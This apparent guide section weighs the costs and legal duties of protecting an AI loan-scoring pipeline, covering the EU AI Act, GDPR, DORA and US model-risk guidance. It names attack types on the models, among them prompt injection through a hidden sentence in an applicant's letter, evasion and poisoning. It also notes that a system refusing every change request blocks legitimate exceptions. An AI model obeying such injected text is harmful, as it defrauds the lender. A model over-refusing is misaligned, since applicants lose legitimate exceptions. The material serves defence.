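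Testing can continue during normal operation. Zunger recommends sending a random sample of decisions to several reviewers in parallel and monitoring how often they agree.

These results hold only for the configuration tested. Roy and colleagues warn that changing the model, instructions, rules or permissions can alter the behaviour that the decision to use a system was based on. Such a change can happen without notice. Yang sent 112 batches of cases to one model, and an older version answered 50 of them. In 36 of those 50, the only sign of the older version was a field recorded with each call. The lender can compare the model version recorded in each recommendation with the one it tested, and repeat the tests when they differ.

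### Measures to report

The right-hand column gives results from an invented exercise with 200 attacks.

| Measure | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Share of attacks that end in a payout | 6% (12 of 200) |
| Loss per successful attack | Money paid out and not recovered, divided by the number of successes | €6,500 |
| Clean cases wrongly stopped | Share of sound, unmanipulated applications that the pipeline holds or refuses | 15% held, 0.7% refused |
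| Time to detection | Time from the first manipulated application to the first alarm on which someone acts | 3 days |
| Time to recovery | Time from that alarm until checked models are working under normal limits again | 9 hours |

The attack success rate needs a baseline. In *LongPIBench* (2026), some models produced the result the attacker wanted in 2% or 3% of cases without any injected text. The lender should also submit the 200 applications without the manipulation. If it still pays out 4 of them, the manipulation accounts for only about 8 of the 12 payouts.

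Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a success rate counts minor and severe attacks equally, so the lender should also report the loss. The clean cases should include exceptions that an authorised officer has approved. Roy and colleagues note that a system can resist attacks by refusing every request to change a decision, but it then also blocks legitimate exceptions.

Together, the measures give an estimate of what an attack costs before the lender notices it. If an attacker submits 30 applications a day, the expected loss is

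30 · 0.06 · €6,500 · 3 days = €35,100

Detecting the attack after one day instead of three would reduce this to €11,700, as would cutting the attack success rate from 6% to 2%.

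## What the controls cost and what the law requires

A lender can also harden the model itself by training it to resist attacks. Raff and colleagues argue that most companies should first improve the system around the model, for example with signed training data, restrictions on who can submit cases, and random audits. These measures create extra work but don't reduce the model's accuracy on honest cases, whereas hardening usually does. Training a hardened model can also take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computing. In a 2020 survey that Raff and colleagues cite, only 6 of 28 companies were ready to assign staff to the task.

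### When a hardened model pays for itself

The earlier comparison of an ordinary and a hardened model is based on the expected cost per case. The ordinary model has accuracy A, and hardening reduces this by z. A share p of all cases are attacks. An ordinary error costs cₙ and a successful attack costs cₐ. As before, the comparison makes two assumptions that favour hardening: every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, and the hardened model errs on attacks at the same rate as on other cases.

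Ordinary model: (1 − p)(1 − A)cₙ + p · cₐ

Hardened model: (1 − p)(1 − A + z)cₙ + p(1 − A + z)cₐ

If both kinds of error cost the same, dividing by that cost leaves 1 − A + pA for the ordinary model and 1 − A + z for the hardened one. Hardening therefore pays when

z < pA

In the earlier example, with 95% accuracy and 1% attacks, this allows a loss of 0.95 percentage points. If a successful attack costs k times as much as an ordinary error, the same comparison gives

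z < k · pA / (1 − p + k · p)

The table shows the largest acceptable loss of accuracy, in percentage points, for a model that is 95% accurate.

| Cost of a successful attack | Attacks are 1% of cases | Attacks are 0.1% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Same as an ordinary error | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| 10 times as much | 8.7 | 0.94 |
| 50 times as much | 31.9 | 4.5 |

The 31.9-point figure means that a model with only 63% accuracy would be worth using. Out of 10,000 cases, the unhardened model makes 495 ordinary errors and lets 100 attacks succeed, which cost as much as another 5,000 errors. The hardened model makes about 3,650 ordinary errors but lets only 37 attacks succeed, so the total cost is the same. Even so, no lender would want to misjudge more than a third of its honest applicants.

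The other controls greatly reduce the loss of accuracy that is acceptable when hardening the model. In the loan example, an ordinary error costs €500 and a successful attack €6,500, so hardening could acceptably lower accuracy by up to 11 points. If the rest of the pipeline stops 94% of the manipulated applications that deceive the model, each deception costs the lender only €390 on average, less than an ordinary error, and the acceptable loss falls to about 0.7 points. This supports the advice to improve the surrounding system first.

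The savings from hardening must also exceed the cost of the extra training. With equal error costs, hardening avoids a net pA − z errors per case. If it reduces accuracy by half a percentage point and an error costs €500, the lender saves €2.25 per application, or €67,500 per quarter. (The paper's equation for this step has a sign error, but its simplified result is correct.) A lender that retrains every quarter could easily afford the extra training for a small scoring model that normally costs a few euros in computing to train. If an ordinary training run cost €1,000, a hundredfold increase would exceed the quarterly saving.

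### How likely an attack is

Raff and colleagues rank attacks by type and by how much the attacker knows about the model.

| Attack | Attacker sees only inputs and outputs | Attacker knows some details | Attacker has full access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Realistic | Realistic | Impractical |
| Copying the model or extracting its training data | Solvable | Solvable | Impractical |
| Poisoning | Unrealistic | Unrealistic | Impractical |

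They consider full-access attacks impractical because anyone with that much access usually has an easier way to do harm. An intruder in the lender's systems might change a payment record instead of computing an altered application. Under realistic conditions, attacks on image classifiers with partial knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% with full access. "Solvable" means that established techniques, such as differential privacy, reduce the risk. Differential privacy adds random noise so that answers reveal little about any one person. Poisoning ranks lowest because tests have often found it ineffective and a company can return to an earlier version of its data.

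Raff and colleagues also reviewed eight publicly reported cases, drawn mainly from a catalogue kept by MITRE, a US research organisation. Three were academic demonstrations, such as a printed patch on a hat that confused face recognition. In two others, researchers found ways past a commercial virus scanner and a spam filter and told the vendors. In the only case involving a known theft, fraudsters used stolen photos and deepfakes to pass face recognition at a Chinese tax office and obtained $77 million with false invoices. Raff and colleagues recommend registering people in person and issuing them cryptographic keys, which would have helped more than a better face-recognition model.

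They judged that hardened models helped most after a data theft that gave attackers full access, and in products that customers could take apart, such as the virus scanner.

### Where the argument is weaker

The break-even formula needs a value for p, and few companies have one. Random audits can provide an upper limit, but a limit of 1% may be too loose to show whether hardening is worthwhile. With equal error costs, hardening that reduces accuracy by half a percentage point would be worthwhile if p were 1% but not if it were 0.1%.

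Raff and colleagues inferred the ranking's values from each scenario and their own judgement, with an average company in mind, rather than measuring them. Publicly reported cases are also a poor guide to how often attacks happen, because companies may not notice an attack or may keep it quiet.

*FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) proposes scoring each system separately. The system's owner answers a questionnaire about the system and one type of attacker, such as a customer or an employee. Software then ranks the possible attacks by combining their feasibility, potential impact and success rates in published experiments. The paper reports that the results agreed well with expert analysis in tests on six applications. However, published success rates often come from experiments that gave the attacker unrealistic freedom, so a lender should check the assumptions behind any score.

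Prompt injection is the biggest gap in the ranking because none of the eight cases involved hidden instructions to a language model. Raff and colleagues expect few attacks from people who see only inputs and outputs, but an applicant can hide a sentence in a letter with almost no effort. Some job applicants already hide text in their résumés, though it seldom contains instructions. The lender therefore shouldn't assume that p is close to zero for an LLM that reads letters.

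Limiting what the letter can change is still safer than relying on hardening the LLM. The formula assumes that a hardened model resists nearly all attacks, which the tests by Nasr and colleagues make doubtful for LLMs.

Raff and colleagues make an exception for banks and other financial institutions, which face constant attacks because the rewards are high, and for governments and companies that supply models to others. They advise all three to assess which models are at risk, harden the most exposed ones and change the surrounding processes. Other companies should at least plan to harden their models in the long term, because attackers will target them once other routes become harder.

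Breier, Baldwin and colleagues made the broader point earlier, in *Risk Management Framework for Machine Learning Security* (2020). They noted that machine-learning researchers almost always tried to reduce risk by building more robust models, but that a company can also avoid a risk, transfer it or accept it. A lender that stops lending online to unknown applicants avoids a risk, and one that buys fraud insurance transfers it.

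### A second model and extra reviews

The same reasoning applies to other controls. Suppose a lender with one model receives 100 manipulated applications a month, pays out on 6 of them and loses €6,500 on each of the 6, or €39,000 in total. The lender adds a second model to check the 4,000 applications that the first one approves each month. At 50 cents per application, these checks cost €2,000. The second model wrongly flags 5% of the applications, or 200, and an officer reviews these for €20 each, which adds €4,000. The total cost is €6,000 a month.

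The second model pays for itself if it catches at least 15% of the frauds that currently get through. If it catches 45%, it saves €17,550 a month. If it shares so many weaknesses with the first model that it catches only 10%, it saves €3,900 a month, less than it costs. At a 45% catch rate, it breaks even at about 34 manipulated applications a month. These figures leave out the ordinary errors that the second model would also catch.

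Extra review by officers is harder to justify for every case. Reviewing all 4,000 approvals would cost €80,000. If officers recognise 65% of frauds, they would prevent losses of €25,350. A review pays only when the probability of fraud is above

€20 / (0.65 · €6,500) ≈ 0.47%

The probability of fraud is 0.15% across all the approvals. If the lender can pick out 500 applications that contain four of the six frauds, the probability among those is 0.8%, and each €20 review saves about €34.

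All these sums leave out the harm to applicants. A wrong refusal may cost the lender €200 in profit and leave the applicant without a car or a job. The law can therefore require a control that costs the lender more than it saves.

### Which business uses are high-risk in the EU

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on high-risk systems. Annex III of the Act lists the uses that count as high-risk.

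| Business use | On the high-risk list? |
|---|---|
| Assessing a person's creditworthiness | Yes |
| Detecting financial fraud | No, the entry on credit scoring excludes it |
| Filtering job applications or evaluating candidates | Yes |
| Assessing risk and setting prices for a person's life or health insurance | Yes |
| Assessing a company's creditworthiness | No, the entry covers only natural persons |
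| Checking a supplier's invoice | No |

The Act lists credit scoring because, according to its preamble, a score can determine access to money, housing and electricity and may perpetuate discrimination. The lender's loan models are therefore on the list. A separate detector that only looks for fraud should fall under the exception. If one model produces both a credit score and a fraud flag, the flag is unlikely to exempt the score. William Fry, an Irish law firm, notes that life and health insurance has no such exception, so a fraud-detection function there is not high-risk only if it is a separate system with its own purpose.

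The Act exempts some listed systems that don't materially influence a decision. But AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, explains that this exemption never covers a listed system that profiles people, meaning that it evaluates personal aspects such as their finances. A lender therefore can't avoid the duties by arguing that its model only makes recommendations. The European Commission discusses a recruitment system that recommends which jobseekers to refer to employers. That system doesn't qualify for the exemption either, because its recommendations directly affect who gets referred.

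The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) address such questions in detail. They are a consultation draft, and even final guidelines would explain the law without adding duties.

### Human oversight and resilience under the AI Act

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. The provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it into use under its own name. The deployer is the company that uses it. A lender that builds and uses its own scoring model is both provider and deployer.

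Under the article, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, spot anomalies, and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and stop the system. The article doesn't require a person to approve every loan. It generally requires two people to confirm a result only for remote biometric identification.

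Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* describes responsibility for this bias as unevenly divided between providers and deployers. The provider has to enable overseers to be aware of the bias, but the deployer controls the deadlines and bonuses that encourage officers to follow the model. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. An officer who needs a sales manager's permission to refuse a loan would hardly have that authority. The experiments on loan officers and recruiters address whether such oversight works in practice.

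Article 15 deals with accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Its provisions correspond to several controls in the loan pipeline:

- The system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans, is one permitted way to achieve this, but the article doesn't make it compulsory.
- The system must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to change its outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities.
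- Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks, including poisoning and evasion.
- Providers must state the system's accuracy in its instructions for use.

Under recital 75 of the Act, a fail-safe plan is a mechanism that safely interrupts the system when it detects certain anomalies or leaves predetermined limits. Holding payouts after an alarm would fit this description. The article covers "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which seems broad enough to include prompt injection through a hidden line in a letter, although the article doesn't name prompt injection.

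The article doesn't set a maximum attack success rate either. It requires an "appropriate" level of robustness and provides for the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks. A lender that reports its own results against adaptive attackers would have better evidence of robustness than one that only lists its controls.

### The postponed dates

These duties were due to apply to the uses in Annex III from August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards were late. For AI systems that fall under the product-safety laws in Annex I, such as those for medical devices, the duties apply from 2 August 2028.

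A system already in use on the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although public authorities must make their high-risk systems comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private lender could therefore have a reason to put off improvements. Replacing one model with three, for example, might count as a significant change and bring the whole system under the Act. It is less clear whether routine retraining would.

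Providers and deployers must already take measures to support AI literacy among the staff who operate their systems. Before the amendment, they had to ensure a sufficient level of literacy.

### When a score is itself a decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies, whether or not the software counts as AI. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A refusal under the lender's fixed 40% repayment rule is therefore an automated decision, just like one that follows a model's "decline".

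A company may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises them, or if the person has explicitly consented. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, state their point of view and contest the decision. If the lender automatically refuses 6,000 applicants a month and 5% of them ask for human review, its officers must do 300 extra reviews. At 15 minutes each, these reviews add 75 hours a month to a workload that already exceeds the time the officers have.

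The Court of Justice of the European Union extended this protection in its SCHUFA judgment of 7 December 2023, case C-634/21. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a lender a negative assessment of a woman, and the lender then refused her a loan. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated her score, it gave only general information. SCHUFA argued that the lender, not the agency, made the decision.

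The Court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise, there would be a gap in people's protection, because the agency would not be responsible for a decision and the lender usually couldn't explain how the score was produced. The Court left the German court to determine how strongly the lender had relied on the score. The German court had reported that banks almost always refuse consumer loans when the score is too low.

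Separating the model from the decision module therefore doesn't settle who legally makes the decision. If the lender rents its scoring model and refuses nearly everyone with a low score, the supplier may be making automated decisions under Article 22. Adding a loan officer helps only if she has real influence over the decision. Under guidance that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, a token human check doesn't count as human involvement, and the reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the result. The guidance isn't binding, but a lender whose officers reject the model's correct approvals as often as its wrong ones would struggle to show that it meets this test.

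### Rules for banks in the EU and the US

EU banks must also comply with the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), Regulation (EU) 2022/2554, which has applied since 17 January 2025. It covers many other financial companies, such as payment institutions and insurers, although a consumer lender without a banking licence may fall outside it. DORA applies to information technology in general and has no separate rules for AI models.

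Its duties are more specific than those of the AI Act in several places. Banks must have mechanisms to detect anomalies and identify potential single points of failure, and they must test their continuity plans at least once a year. Except at the smallest companies, the tests must include cyberattack scenarios and a switch to backup systems, similar to the failover drill described earlier. Before signing a contract for a service that supports a critical or important function, a bank must consider whether it could easily replace the supplier and whether it already depends on closely connected ones. It also needs an exit plan. Using three models from different suppliers could make replacement easier but would give the bank more contracts to manage.

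In the US, the main document on bank models is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other regulators on 17 April. It replaced the 2011 guidance, which many older articles cite as SR 11-7. It sets no enforceable standards, and banks will not face supervisory criticism for failing to follow it. Regulators can still act if poor model management breaks a law or amounts to an unsafe or unsound practice. The guidance is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

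The guidance covers only part of a pipeline like the lender's. It applies to a statistical scoring model but not to generative or agentic AI, so the LLM that reads letters is outside its scope. Its definition of a model also excludes fixed rules with no statistical or economic theory behind them, which would usually leave out the hard limits and a rule-based fallback. The Federal Reserve still expects banks to determine the right controls for excluded tools through their own risk management.

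For models within its scope, the guidance recommends assessing risks both individually and together, because shared data, assumptions or methods can affect several models at once. It also recommends "effective challenge", which is critical analysis by experts who are independent enough to be objective and have enough standing to bring about changes. Banks should also validate and monitor rented models, even if the vendor keeps the code and data secret.

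*Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin with which the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued the same guidance, also withdrew the OCC's 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models. It announced that the agencies would ask for information on how banks use AI, including generative and agentic systems. Such a request creates no new rules, as The Financial Express noted in June 2026, but it helps regulators decide whether to act.
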